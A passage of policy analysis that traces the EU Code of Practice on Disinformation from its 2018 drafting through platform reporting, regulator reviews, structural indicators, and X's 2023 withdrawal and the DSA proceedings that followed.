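In May 2018 the Commission convened a forum with two groups. A Working Group of platforms and advertising associations wrote the code, and a Sounding Board of media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics advised on it. The Working Group presented the code as the non-regulatory first step that the Commission's expert group had suggested.

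Nine days before publication, the draft code was still in dispute. *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (European Commission, 2018), the minutes of that meeting, shows that the Commission wanted an explicit promise to disclose how political ads were targeted, a commitment on advertising revenue that covered everyone who spreads disinformation, and indicators of both whether companies had implemented the code and whether it worked. The Sounding Board's spokesperson said the board could not support the draft. The representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists then left the meeting.

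The companies accepted some smaller requests, such as wording to protect anonymous accounts. The final text did not commit them to disclosing targeting criteria, and the only example in its commitment on advertising revenue was people who misrepresent themselves. The code's indicators were mostly actions that a company might describe.

In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), the advisers found that the code had "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives or KPIs" (key performance indicators), and no tool for compliance or enforcement. They concluded that the code was not even self-regulation, which under the EU's definition includes monitoring and enforcement. Some of the advisers represented broadcasters and publishers, which compete with platforms for advertising, but the code's text supports their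 findings. In *The European Approach to Disinformation*, De Gregorio and Pollicino (2024) also describe its obligations as vague, with almost no criteria for verifying them.

### What the companies promised

The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* has 15 commitments in five fields:

- **Advertising revenue:** policies that make it harder to earn money from disinformation.
- **Political advertising:** clear labels, public disclosure of ads for or against a candidate or a referendum, and "reasonable efforts" towards disclosing issue-based ads, which concern topics such as immigration rather than a named candidate.
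- **Integrity of services:** policies against fake accounts and the misuse of bots.
- **Consumers:** investment in tools that help people judge news, and in ranking systems that favour reliable information.
- **Researchers:** support for independent research, including some access to data.

Many of these promises are to make an effort. A company that spent one euro on ranking reliable information higher would have met the literal terms of its promise to "invest in technological means" for that purpose.

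Each signatory chose its own commitments and could drop any at any time by giving notice. Twitter left out two of the commitments on consumers, including the one on ranking. Signatories had to publish a yearly report, but the code listed only what the report "may include". They also promised to choose an independent organisation to review the reports. If a signatory broke its commitments, the others could invite it to leave.

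### The monthly reports before the 2019 elections

The Commission used the European Parliament elections of May 2019 as a test case, as the Sounding Board had suggested. From January to May, Google, Facebook and Twitter reported monthly on advertising revenue, political ads and fake accounts. After the January reports, the Commission was "deeply concerned" that the platforms had given no benchmarks for measuring progress, according to a statement republished by the fact-checking site StopFake. In March, Twitter gave no figures on advertising revenue, according to the Benton Institute's *Code of practice against disinformation*.

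The April reports contained many more numbers, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2019) reviewed. For example, YouTube removed over 900,000 channels in April for spam, deceptive practices and scams, compared with a million in March.

That total has no denominator, such as the number of such channels on the platform. A platform that hosts 1 million of them and catches 90% removes 900,000, and so does a platform that hosts 9 million and catches 10%. For the same reason, the fall since March could mean that there was less spam or that YouTube had got worse at finding it. The figure was also global, whereas the code applied only to services in Europe. It counted scams and spam of every kind, so nobody outside the company could tell how many of the channels had spread disinformation.

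Google's advertising figures were better in that the company broke them down by member state. It reported 35,428 actions in April against EU-based advertisers for misrepresentation. But its misrepresentation policy was broad, and the Commission noted that not every violation involved disinformation. The Commission asked all three companies for data that would show the effect of their policies.

Facebook later reported that it had found 99.6% of the fake accounts it acted on in the second quarter of 2020 before any user reported them. This percentage excludes the fake accounts Facebook missed, so it doesn't measure what share of all fake accounts the company caught.

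A German case shows how much a count of disabled accounts could leave out. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but researchers still found a large network of suspicious accounts promoting the party Alternative für Deutschland before the May elections. The party received 86% of all shares on German political Facebook, although it never exceeded 15% in the polls in the preceding months.

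### The advertising data that regulators could not get

Google, Facebook and Twitter each opened an ad library, a searchable archive of the political ads they had carried, so the public could look at individual ads as well as totals. The European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), which brings together national broadcasting regulators, checked the libraries in 13 countries in May 2019.

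The ad libraries didn't show which political ads the platforms had failed to label, so the regulators needed to search the ads that had not been classified as political. On 6 May they asked the platforms for every ad shown between 13 and 18 May, with the advertiser, country, target group and price range. The platforms replied on 23 and 24 May, when voting had begun, and described their search tools instead of supplying the data. Google wrote that its systems "are not geared to build that sort of a database". ERGA asked again in October, also without success.

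ERGA's *Report of the activities carried out to assist the European Commission* (2019) therefore relied on spot checks and on data that the platforms had already filtered. The regulators confirmed that the platforms' ad libraries existed in every country they examined, but found that the libraries were incomplete and that the platforms had not labelled all political ads correctly.

Colliver (2020) reached similar conclusions in *Cracking the Code*, an evaluation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. One of her examples is from France, which bans political advertising just before an election. Facebook removed 31% of the ads in its French library during election week, including at least 12 that were illegal under French law. The authorities could then no longer use the library to investigate the removed ads.

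### ERGA's review of the first year

The companies published their first yearly self-assessments in October 2019, and regulators in 13 countries set out to verify them. The regulators used a common list of questions, tried the platforms' tools from ordinary accounts, and consulted fact-checkers, researchers and consumer groups. All 13 examined the commitments on consumers and researchers. A few also looked at other areas, including political ads during elections in Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom.

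ERGA (2020) reported that the platforms' self-assessments contained so little country-level information that regulators had almost nothing to verify. In November, ERGA and the Commission sent the platforms specific questions about the 13 countries, but the answers were again generic. The German and Italian regulators had no dataset at all on advertising revenue. A German expert pointed out that platforms gave their commercial partners far more data than they gave regulators, which makes it hard to accept that privacy or security prevented them from sharing it with regulators.

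Where regulators could check something for themselves, they found faults that the companies' totals would never have shown:

- Google reported that two of its news features were available in Slovakia, and the Slovak regulator found that they were not.
- Twitter's ad library went offline for the two weeks before Poland's election in October 2019 and returned immediately after polling day.
- About 60,000 ads were reported missing from Facebook's archive two days before the British election in December.

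The signatories never appointed the independent reviewer, who would have been another check on them, and ERGA called this a breach of the code. It recommended common definitions, regular data for each country, and a move to co-regulation with a formal backstop. As a group of regulators, ERGA had an interest in recommending more powers for regulators, but the platforms twice failed to provide the data it had asked for, which is good evidence that requests alone were not enough.

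### The Commission's own assessment

In September 2020 the Commission's staff published a broader review, the *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. They drew on the self-assessments, ERGA's findings, the Commission's report on the elections, and a study by the consultancy VVA, which had interviewed signatories, regulators and outside experts. They sorted the code's shortcomings into four groups: uneven application across platforms and countries, a lack of shared definitions, gaps in what the code covered, and the limits of self-regulation.

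Several of these problems go back to the drafting. In 2018 the Commission asked for a commitment against everyone who profits from disinformation, but did not get it. Two years later, its staff found that platforms had concentrated on "imposter websites", which misrepresent who they are, and that it was unclear whether platforms had acted against sites that openly and persistently publish falsehoods. The code also left signatories to define issue-based advertising, and only Facebook had done so.

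The staff observed that the only sanction was expulsion, which depended on companies being willing to repudiate a peer. The authorities were "still very much reliant on the willingness of platforms to share information and data".

To fill the gap, VVA proposed two kinds of indicators. Service-level indicators would measure the results of each platform's policies. Structural indicators would be based on a representative panel of volunteers in each member state whose online news use would be monitored. Researchers could then estimate how often people came across known sources of disinformation and whether that changed over time. Unlike a count of deleted accounts, this estimate could rise if the companies' efforts failed.

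### COVID-19 reporting and the Court of Auditors

By then the Commission had started another round of reporting, asking signatories in June 2020 for monthly reports on what they were doing about COVID-19 disinformation. The European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), an audit of the EU's whole response to disinformation, examined some of the results.

The problems of 2019 had returned. Facebook put warning screens on over 4.1 million items in the EU in July and 4.6 million in August, an increase of about 12%. The increase could reflect more false posts, more work by fact-checkers or better matching of copies. Google blocked or removed over 82.5 million ads related to COVID-19 in eight months, while Twitter reported finding no promoted tweets containing misinformation. The two companies counted different things, so these figures do not show whether Twitter had less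 misinformation in its ads or checked them less carefully. The Commission still considered the reports a good overview of the platforms' actions. That may be fair, but such an overview does not show what effect the actions had.

The European Court of Auditors interviewed stakeholders and examined the companies' reports and the earlier evaluations. It found that the companies' figures measured only output and were of limited use because they lacked baselines and the Commission could not verify them. It also criticised the Commission, which had not given signatories a new reporting template or more meaningful indicators by the time of the audit. None of the evaluations had led to changes in the code. The auditors concluded that the code had made platforms take a stance against disinformation but had not made them accountable.

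### What the code achieved

The ad libraries were an improvement. Before spring 2019, people in the EU outside the United Kingdom had no comparable way to find out who was paying for political ads on these platforms or how much they were spending. Anyone could learn from the libraries that Facebook had carried some 444,000 political ads in the EU between March and September 2019, for about €31.5 million. Colliver, who is otherwise critical of the code, credits it with prompting this progress.

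Companies had good reasons to give way on this point. They had already built ad archives for the United States, so extending them to Europe cost less than building new ones, and they earned little from political ads. The Trump and Clinton campaigns together accounted for about 0.3% of Facebook's revenue in 2016. This fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which firms agree to measures that cost them less than the law they fear.

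Monitoring probably helped too. The European Commission found that work on consumers and researchers lagged behind the three fields covered by the monthly election reports. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because the Commission chose those fields for their importance to the elections, and companies had their own reasons to avoid another scandal over election interference. But the libraries also had a fixed deadline, and outsiders could open and partly test them.

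### The 2021 guidance

In May 2021 the European Commission published detailed guidance on fixing the shortcomings its assessment had found. A new code would need more precise commitments and definitions, wider participation, better data access for researchers, and proper monitoring with common indicators. In 2018 the Commission had still been suggesting such improvements at a meeting days before the code's publication, but this time the companies had its expectations in writing before they began to redraft.

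The guidance left much of the measurement to be worked out. In *Monitoring of the COVID19 Disinformation* (December 2021), ERGA urged the quick creation of a task force to develop a monitoring framework for the new code. The code's reporting indicators followed in 2022.

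## The 2022 disinformation code: detailed indicators and what companies reported

On paper, the disinformation code that 34 signatories presented in June 2022 addressed many of the objections to its predecessor. The companies agreed to answer the same questions in the same format, give figures for each member state and report on a fixed schedule. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) counts 44 commitments in the code, divided into 128 measures. This section describes the code as it stood before several companies cut their commitments in 2025.

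### Commitments, measures and indicators

Six of the code's nine sections deal with disinformation itself, covering advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts and other manipulation, and support for users, researchers and fact-checkers. The other three set up a public website, a permanent task force and a monitoring system.

Most measures in the six main sections come with reporting indicators. Companies describe what they have done under qualitative reporting elements and give numbers under service level indicators. The European Commission puts the total at 152, although the 111 descriptions and 42 numbers it lists add up to 153. ERGA, the group of media regulators that had twice asked for advertising data in 2019 and not received it, developed the reporting template in consultation with the signatories. A form on the Transparency Centre, the code's public website, has a box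 for the description, with a suggested limit of 2,000 characters (about 300 words), and boxes for the number and the method used to produce it.

Very large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. The website opened in February 2023, nearly two months late. By then, 30 signatories had filed their first reports, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, according to the European Commission's *Signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023).

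The Commission chairs the task force, which can amend the code. According to ERGA (2023), the other members are the signatories, the EU's diplomatic service, ERGA itself and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. Some commitments consist largely of working with the task force. Outsiders cannot see its minutes, so they cannot tell whether a company that reports taking part has contributed anything.

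The code also does not name a body that must check whether the reports are complete and true, as Park and Mündges point out in *CoP Monitor*, a longer report on the same data as their 2024 article. The signatories had promised to pay for audits of their own compliance but showed little sign of progress on this in 2023. The first reports from the five largest companies ran to 859 pages. EDMO (2024) warned that the volume of information and persistent gaps in the data made evaluation slow and labour-intensive.

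### One fact-checking measure, from promise to answer

In Commitment 31, platforms promise to use fact-checkers' work consistently in their services. Measure 31.2 covers the means, such as labels on false posts. Under the matching indicator, 31.1.1, platforms are supposed to report country-level figures on how their services use fact-checks and what impact these have. Park, Mündges and their colleagues graded the answers that companies filed in early 2023 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

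YouTube supplied no figure and received a 1. It explained that its use of fact-checks "does not involve taking specific actions" on the content in question. But elsewhere in the same report it described panels that show fact-checks above search results, and it could presumably have counted how often people saw or opened them.

LinkedIn, which also received a 1, reported that fact-checkers had reviewed 252 pieces of content, but it did not break the figure down by country or say what happened after the reviews.

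Facebook reported 150,000 articles by outside fact-checkers and received a 3, the top grade, which means that its owner, Meta, answered the question properly. The assessors called LinkedIn's figure markedly low by comparison, but the two companies counted different things, and a professional network probably carries fewer false news stories. A count of articles also cannot show whether the corrections reached the people who had seen the false posts.

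Meta's next report came closer to measuring an effect. According to the European Commission, more than 40 million pieces of content on Facebook received a fact-checking label in the first half of 2023, and 37% of users who were about to share such content cancelled when they saw the warning. Only Meta could have produced this number, but it needs a comparison, because some users would have cancelled anyway. If 10% would have done so, the warning accounts for 27 of the 37 percentage points. Meta could measure the actual share by leaving the warning off for a small random group of users.

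### How complete the first reports were

For the article and the longer report, two assessors independently read the answers in each of the six main sections. They noted whether any of the requested descriptions or numbers were missing and gave each measure a grade. Mündges and Park then settled every disagreement.

| Company | Average grade (1–3) | Measures with numbers missing or unsound | Measures with descriptions missing or incomplete |
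|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 64% | 55% |
| All except Twitter | 2.0 | 58% | 49% |

Twitter left many sections of its report blank and quit the code a few months later, so the last row best represents the companies that were trying to comply.

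The 55% is a share of measures, and a measure counted as incomplete if the company left out even one relevant aspect. The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds* wrongly presents it as a share of "qualitative information requests". If ten measures each ask for five things and a company omits one thing from five of the measures, it has answered 45 of the 50 requests, or 90%, but half of its measures count as incomplete. The assessors also recorded a number as missing if the company supplied it but calculated it badly. The percentages therefore show how often an answer had some fault, and the companies may have left out much less than half of what the code requested.

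The grades give a better idea of how serious the faults were. Most companies averaged about 2, the grade for an answer that shows effort but has notable problems. Mündges and Park acknowledge that the grading is partly subjective, and they do not report how often the two assessors agreed, so the differences of a tenth or two between Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok are weak evidence that one reported better than another.

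Scores varied more between sections of the code than between companies. Support for researchers scored 1.6, with incomplete descriptions for 83% of measures and faulty numbers for 89%. Political advertising scored highest, at 2.2, and every company that took on the section's commitments provided the numbers. However, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter said that they banned political ads and that most of the section did not apply to them. The assessors did not test whether the companies enforced these bans, and earlier research had found TikTok's enforcement inadequate.

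The method's main limit is that the assessors graded whether a company had answered the question and only occasionally checked whether the answer was true. In principle, a company could have invented a full set of plausible figures and received a 3.

### Answers that fitted the form but not the question

Some companies answered a different question from the one in the template. When asked about tools that improve critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. LinkedIn was asked for its plans to involve EDMO in fact-checking and replied that it stood "ready to cooperate" at the appropriate time. The tools that Google and Microsoft listed for fact-checkers were features available to anyone with a website. Meta had to explain how its warning labels reflected scientific evidence. It wrote that it consulted experts closely but gave little detail.

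Other answers gave totals too broad to be useful. Google cited its payments to an international fact-checking network and to the European Media and Information Fund, but did not give the number of agreements in each country or mention that fact-checking is only one of the fund's four lines of spending. Anyone who counted these payments as support for European fact-checkers would have overestimated that support, and could not have worked out by how much.

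Country figures matter because an EU total can hide a country with no coverage. Meta supplied them for its fact-checking partnerships, which showed that it had partners for almost every member state but none for Malta. In the section on fake accounts and manipulation, 94% of the relevant measures lacked sound numbers, partly because companies left out national figures.

TikTok estimated that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%, about 750 times as high. The companies probably defined fake accounts differently, so comparing the two figures could mislead. Mündges and Park call TikTok's figure implausibly low but did not investigate it.

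Microsoft gave data for LinkedIn on only four of the template's twelve manipulation tactics and said it could not compute the rest. It derived its fake-follower figure from its count of fake accounts, so a fake account that followed 500 people counted once.

Companies also continued to count actions without measuring their effects. Microsoft reported that it had blocked or restricted more than 6.7 million fake LinkedIn accounts in the EU in the first half of 2023. Like YouTube's 2019 count of removed channels, this figure has no denominator. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has shown how an outsider can estimate what a platform misses, by buying fake activity and checking how much stays online. Park and Mündges cite its finding that 90–100% of the fake activity in its tests was still online four weeks after purchase. As in the monitoring rounds of the hate speech code,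 the tester knows exactly what the platform should have caught.

### The companies' replies and the data only they had

In their reports, the companies said many of the gaps were unavoidable. Google and Microsoft (for Bing) said they could not measure the impact of their responses to fact-checks. Park and Mündges doubted this and proposed that a company making such a claim should need an exemption granted by the task force. At the time, a company could declare a question irrelevant or unanswerable without anyone checking the claim.

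Some gaps arose because the process was new. Meta and Microsoft said they would provide better metrics on their work with researchers. TikTok had no tool for giving researchers continuous data when it filed its first report. Within months it introduced one in Europe, along with a public library of commercial content. The European Commission found the second round of reports, in September 2023, more detailed and more stable than the first, though it still wanted "more targeted, complete and meaningful data". Even Kirsty Park, lead author of the critical *CoP Monitor*, told The Journal that the first reports showed "great progress".

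The second round also contained figures that no outsider could have collected, all for the first half of 2023:

- Google rejected 141,823 political ads because the advertiser had failed an identity check, and ran 20,441 in the EU, worth almost €4.5 million.
- By its own classification, Google kept more than €31 million in advertising from reaching disinformation actors in the EU.
- TikTok removed 140,635 videos for breaking its misinformation policy, and those videos had more than a billion views.
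- About 30% of TikTok users who were about to share a video cancelled when they saw an "unverified content" label.

Under the 2018 code, German and Italian regulators could not get any dataset on advertising revenue, so Google's figure was an improvement, even though nobody could verify it. The number of rejected ads suggests that the identity check stopped a large share of attempts, unless advertisers kept resubmitting the same ads.

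TikTok's count of removed videos is the most revealing of the four because it includes the number of views. The videos averaged at least 7,000 views each. A few very popular videos may account for most of the views, but the figure still shows that much of this material reached a large audience before TikTok removed it.

### What researchers and fact-checkers reported

To learn more than the filings could show, EDMO combined a reading of them with a survey. Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, cover the reports for January to June 2024. Two reviewers assessed each of seven services against a grid of yes-or-no questions on eight commitments, and checked claims against outside sources where they could. A typical question was whether the service had reported the number of labelled items for the reviewer's country. Their ratings were as follows:

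| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17: media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High or partial |
| 21: tools to identify disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| 26: access to non-personal data | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| 27: governance of access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| 28: cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
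| 30: cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 31: use of fact-checks in services | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 32: information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

TikTok has two ratings for media literacy because the summary table and the detailed table give different ones. Microsoft's ratings are low throughout, though Botan and Meyer add that its services carry a different kind of risk. Readers cannot tell from the ratings whether reporting had improved since 2023, because the earlier study used a different scale and unit of assessment.

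In the second part of the evaluation, 91 experts from 25 countries rated the platforms' efforts between December 2024 and February 2025. The results of the two parts differed most on data access. TikTok received a high compliance rating for publishing its application process and the number of researchers applying from each country, but its data access was rated poor in the survey. One researcher found that the data from TikTok's interface did not match data collected directly from the site. Meta's report was only partly adequate, but the experts who had used its tools found them useful or very useful, and its data access was rated excellent in the survey.

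These survey ratings are based on very few people's responses. Respondents listed 17 research tools or collaborations for Meta, two for TikTok and none for Microsoft, which was rated "very poor" because they had nothing to rate. This part of the study, which Botan and Meyer call an assessment of effectiveness, measures how useful experts found the platforms' support, not whether that support reduced disinformation.

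*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compares the platforms' reports with the views of 41 fact-checkers in 21 countries, who assessed 50 agreements with platforms. The EDMO survey had the same numbers of fact-checkers and agreements, so the article apparently uses the same responses and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Facebook and Instagram account for 18 agreements each, but Meta owns both, so these are probably mostly the same contracts counted twice.

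The fact-checkers rated their overall experience with Meta and Google as good or fair and with TikTok as poor, though only four agreements were with TikTok. One respondent called Meta's programme outstanding but said yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together. Another said the only data on the impact of their work came from the platforms' own reports, "and we can't verify that it is accurate".

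Botan concludes that the platforms' cooperation is more performative than substantive. The responses are good evidence that fact-checkers seldom learn what a platform does with their work, because most respondents held senior positions and the complaint recurs across platforms. But they don't show that the cooperation was empty, since the same people rated the largest programme favourably. The respondents also had mixed incentives, since fact-checkers want more data and longer contracts, but those who work with Meta have a reason not to antagonise it. Some answered just as Meta was announcing the end of its fact-checking partnerships in the United States.

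Botan's article rates Google "partial" for cooperating with fact-checkers and for using their work, whereas the EDMO evaluation, which Botan co-wrote, rated it "high" for both. The article also covers reports from early 2025, which might explain the difference, but Botan gives no reason for it. If an author using essentially the same grid can arrive at a different rating, a one-step difference on the three-step compliance scale deserves little weight.

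### Structural indicators

All these studies examined what companies did or wrote. In Commitment 41, the signatories also promised to help develop structural indicators to show whether the code reduced disinformation. The first set was due within nine months of signing, but the working group missed the deadline.

EDMO proposed indicators in September 2022 covering six areas: the prevalence of disinformation, its sources, its audience, the money it earns, cooperation with fact-checkers, and spending on fact-checking and the code. The working group narrowed the list to prevalence, sources and audience. Several platforms then offered data, but the datasets were not comparable. The platforms replied that they had done all they could within the time available and within legal constraints. In early 2023 they began looking for an outside contractor, and the working group chose TrustLab, a company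 that sells content monitoring. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned the study.

TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023) was a pilot in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The EDMO proposal ideally required random samples of everything on a platform, which TrustLab could not draw without internal data. It searched each platform for keywords linked to false stories instead, and collected 6,155 posts from the results. Its main measure, which EDMO describes as TrustLab's own addition, was "discoverability":

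$$D = \frac{\text{search results containing false or misleading content}}{\text{all search results examined}}$$

Twitter had the highest figure, at 42.8%, followed by Facebook at 31.3%. YouTube had the lowest, at 8.2%. On Twitter, misleading posts drew nearly twice as much engagement as other posts in the sample.

Like the removal rate under the hate speech code, discoverability does not show how common the problem is across a platform. Most people also don't search for these terms, but see what the platform's feed selects for them. Mündges and Park make this objection and judge the pilot too limited in scale and scope to fulfil Commitment 41. They also find EDMO's own proposal too vague in places, particularly on money.

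The second study, TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), added France and tripled the sample to 18,385 posts. It covered the weeks around the European elections of June 2024 and left out X, which was no longer a signatory. Discoverability was 44% on Facebook and 9% on YouTube, and the platforms ranked in the same order in three successive measurements. The increase on Facebook since the pilot is not a reliable trend, because TrustLab changed the countries covered and the way it balanced the sample.

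TrustLab also recorded whether the platform had put a warning or fact-check on each misleading post. On TikTok 94% had no label, on Instagram 96%, and on Facebook 99%. (The overall figure of 95% in the study's summary matches TikTok and Instagram alone.) These figures suggest that Meta's 40 million labels covered only a small fraction of misleading posts. If 1% of misleading posts carry a label, and 37% of people cancel a share when they see one, labels stop fewer than four in every thousand shares of misleading posts.

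That calculation assumes that people share labelled and unlabelled posts equally often. The true figure could well be higher, because Meta says it makes labelled posts less visible, so a search would tend to miss them, and TrustLab did not check whether labels appeared later. Still, an outside sample can show how large a company's own count is relative to the scale of the problem, which another table of the company's actions could not.

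The estimates for sources of disinformation are weaker. After finding a misleading post, TrustLab checked the account behind it against a list of signs, such as having no profile picture, having fewer than 100 followers, expressing strong political views, or posting on the same topic several times a day. An account with five or more signs counted as a highly probable "disinformation actor". By this test, 12% of the sampled accounts on Facebook and 2% on YouTube were disinformation actors. However, someone with few followers and strong political views who posts often could show several of these signs without intending to deceive anyone.

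The platforms paid for both studies, but TrustLab says it chose its methods without their input, and the results are unflattering enough to Facebook to suggest that Meta did not shape them. The platforms influenced the studies more by not providing data. TrustLab bought its samples from data brokers and asked for direct access to platform data in future studies. There is also no comparable measurement from before June 2022, so TrustLab's figures cannot show whether the code reduced disinformation.

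In 2023 the European Commission asked the signatories to cover more countries and measure other things, such as the money disinformation earns. The most recent measurement, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), comes from SIMODS, a separate project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It estimates how much false or misleading content circulates on very large platforms, how much influence repeat offenders have compared with credible sources, and to what extent such content makes money.

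The project covers six platforms in the same four countries as TrustLab's second study. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that TikTok had the highest prevalence. The second measurement, in October 2025, gave consistent results. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* takes this as confirmation that the indicators capture lasting features of the platforms. The consistency makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but a flaw in the method would also produce consistent results.

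CheckFirst's *SIMODS* notes that the European Media and Information Fund finances the project. Google listed its contributions to that fund in its first report under the code, so the project too depends partly on platform money.

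## Twitter's withdrawal in 2023 and whether signing is voluntary

Twitter signed the strengthened disinformation code in June 2022. Elon Musk took over the company that October, and it left the code in May 2023. Its dealings with the Commission since then are the best evidence so far of what a very large platform risks by staying outside a code the Commission wants it to sign.

### The withdrawal

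Under Musk, Twitter dismissed most of its legal and policy staff. When the signatories filed their first reports in early 2023, Twitter was the only major platform to submit an incomplete one. The Commission said the report was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

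On 26 May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced in a tweet that Twitter was leaving the code. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that the company's obligations remained. The DSA's duties for very large platforms were due to apply from that August. Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023) notes that Twitter had not confirmed or commented on the decision.

Věra Jourová, by then a Commission vice-president, at first said that the code "remains strong". In early June she acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that "by leaving the code, Twitter has attracted a lot of attention", and said that the Commission would scrutinise its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently".

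Twitter, soon renamed X, stayed in the hate speech code and signed the 2025 revision. Staying probably added little to what it had to do because, as Griffin points out, the DSA's own rules on reporting and moderating illegal content had largely superseded the 2016 commitments.

### The proceedings against X

On 18 December 2023, almost seven months after the withdrawal, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the DSA, against X. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists the evidence behind the decision: X's risk assessment, its transparency report, and its replies to questions partly about illegal content after the Hamas attacks on Israel.

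The case has since split into several parts. The dates below come from the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026.

| Subject | Legal ground in the DSA | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks | Article 25(1), deceptive design | Infringement found on 5 December 2025 |
| Advertising archive | Article 39 | Infringement found on 5 December 2025; action plan accepted on 15 July 2026 |
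| Researchers' access to public data | Article 40(12) | Infringement found on 5 December 2025; action plan accepted on 15 July 2026 |
| Illegal content | Duties on systemic risk (Articles 34 and 35) and on handling notices | Open since 18 December 2023; no findings listed |
| Information manipulation | Duties on systemic risk | Open since 18 December 2023; no findings listed |
| Grok and recommender systems | Duties on systemic risk | Open since 26 January 2026; no findings listed |

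The Commission fined X a total of €120 million for the three infringements. It found that X's checkmarks misled users, that its advertisement archive fell short of the disclosure rules, and that it hindered researchers entitled to its public data, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

X then had to propose remedies. In its action plan, it promises to improve the search function of its advertising archive and add more information to it, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to scrape the site. The European Board for Digital Services judged the plan insufficient overall because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it a month later after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months,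 until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU was enforcing its law objectively and had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

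The newest part of the case concerns Grok, an AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had it turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

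### Whether leaving the code counted against X

None of the charges against X is for leaving the code. The three infringements concern duties that apply to every very large platform, whether or not it has signed. The open parts of the case also rest on general duties, and the Commission did not cite the withdrawal as evidence when it opened proceedings.

Recital 104, which covers unexplained refusals to take part in a code, would have been a poor basis for such a charge. The code was self-regulatory when Twitter left it. The DSA's duties did not apply to the company until three months later, and the code did not become part of the DSA until two years later. The recital could matter now if the Commission invited X to join the current version of the code and X refused without giving reasons.

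The Commission had another chance to bring X back into the disinformation code, because X's action plan could have included a commitment to rejoin. The plan covers advertising transparency and data for researchers, which the code also covers. The measures the Commission announced do not include a commitment to rejoin.

This overlap also means that leaving the code freed X from less than it might seem. The DSA has specific articles on advertising archives and data access. It covers fact-checking only through the general duty to reduce risks, so a platform outside the code gains the most freedom there. The part of the Commission's case against X on information manipulation should show how much freedom that is. It covers the effectiveness of Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate corrections to posts, according to CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against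 X under the Digital Services Act*. After almost three years, the Commission has published no findings on this part of the case.

Leaving may still have drawn the scrutiny that Jourová promised, since X was the first platform to face formal proceedings and the first to be fined. But TikTok and Meta had both signed the code, and the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok two months after X and against Meta two months after that. In 2026 TikTok received three sets of preliminary findings, and on 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Google and Microsoft, which also signed, had received only requests for information by early November. The Commission's treatment of a platform seems to depend more on what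 it suspects the platform of doing than on whether the platform signed.

Even so, extra attention can be expensive for a platform that is breaking other rules. Suppose that leaving a code raises the chance of an investigation from 20% to 50%, and that any investigation would find a breach and lead to a €120 million fine. Leaving then costs the platform an expected €36 million, even though the fine is not for leaving. A platform that complies with the DSA would face only the cost of answering the investigators.

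### The argument that codes oblige in practice

Soon after the withdrawal, Vander Maelen and Griffin asked in *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation* whether codes under the DSA are really voluntary. Several provisions of the law describe them as voluntary, but a code lists concrete measures where Article 35 is vague, so following the code is the easiest way for a platform to defend itself. Considering also the legal risks under Recital 104 and the audit rules, they conclude that a company may in practice have to take part, even though the law doesn't formally require it.

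In her 2024 article, Griffin also criticizes Recital 103, which affirms the freedom to decide whether to participate and then calls it important that very large platforms adhere to codes "in certain circumstances". She finds this "paradoxical and arguably disingenuous".

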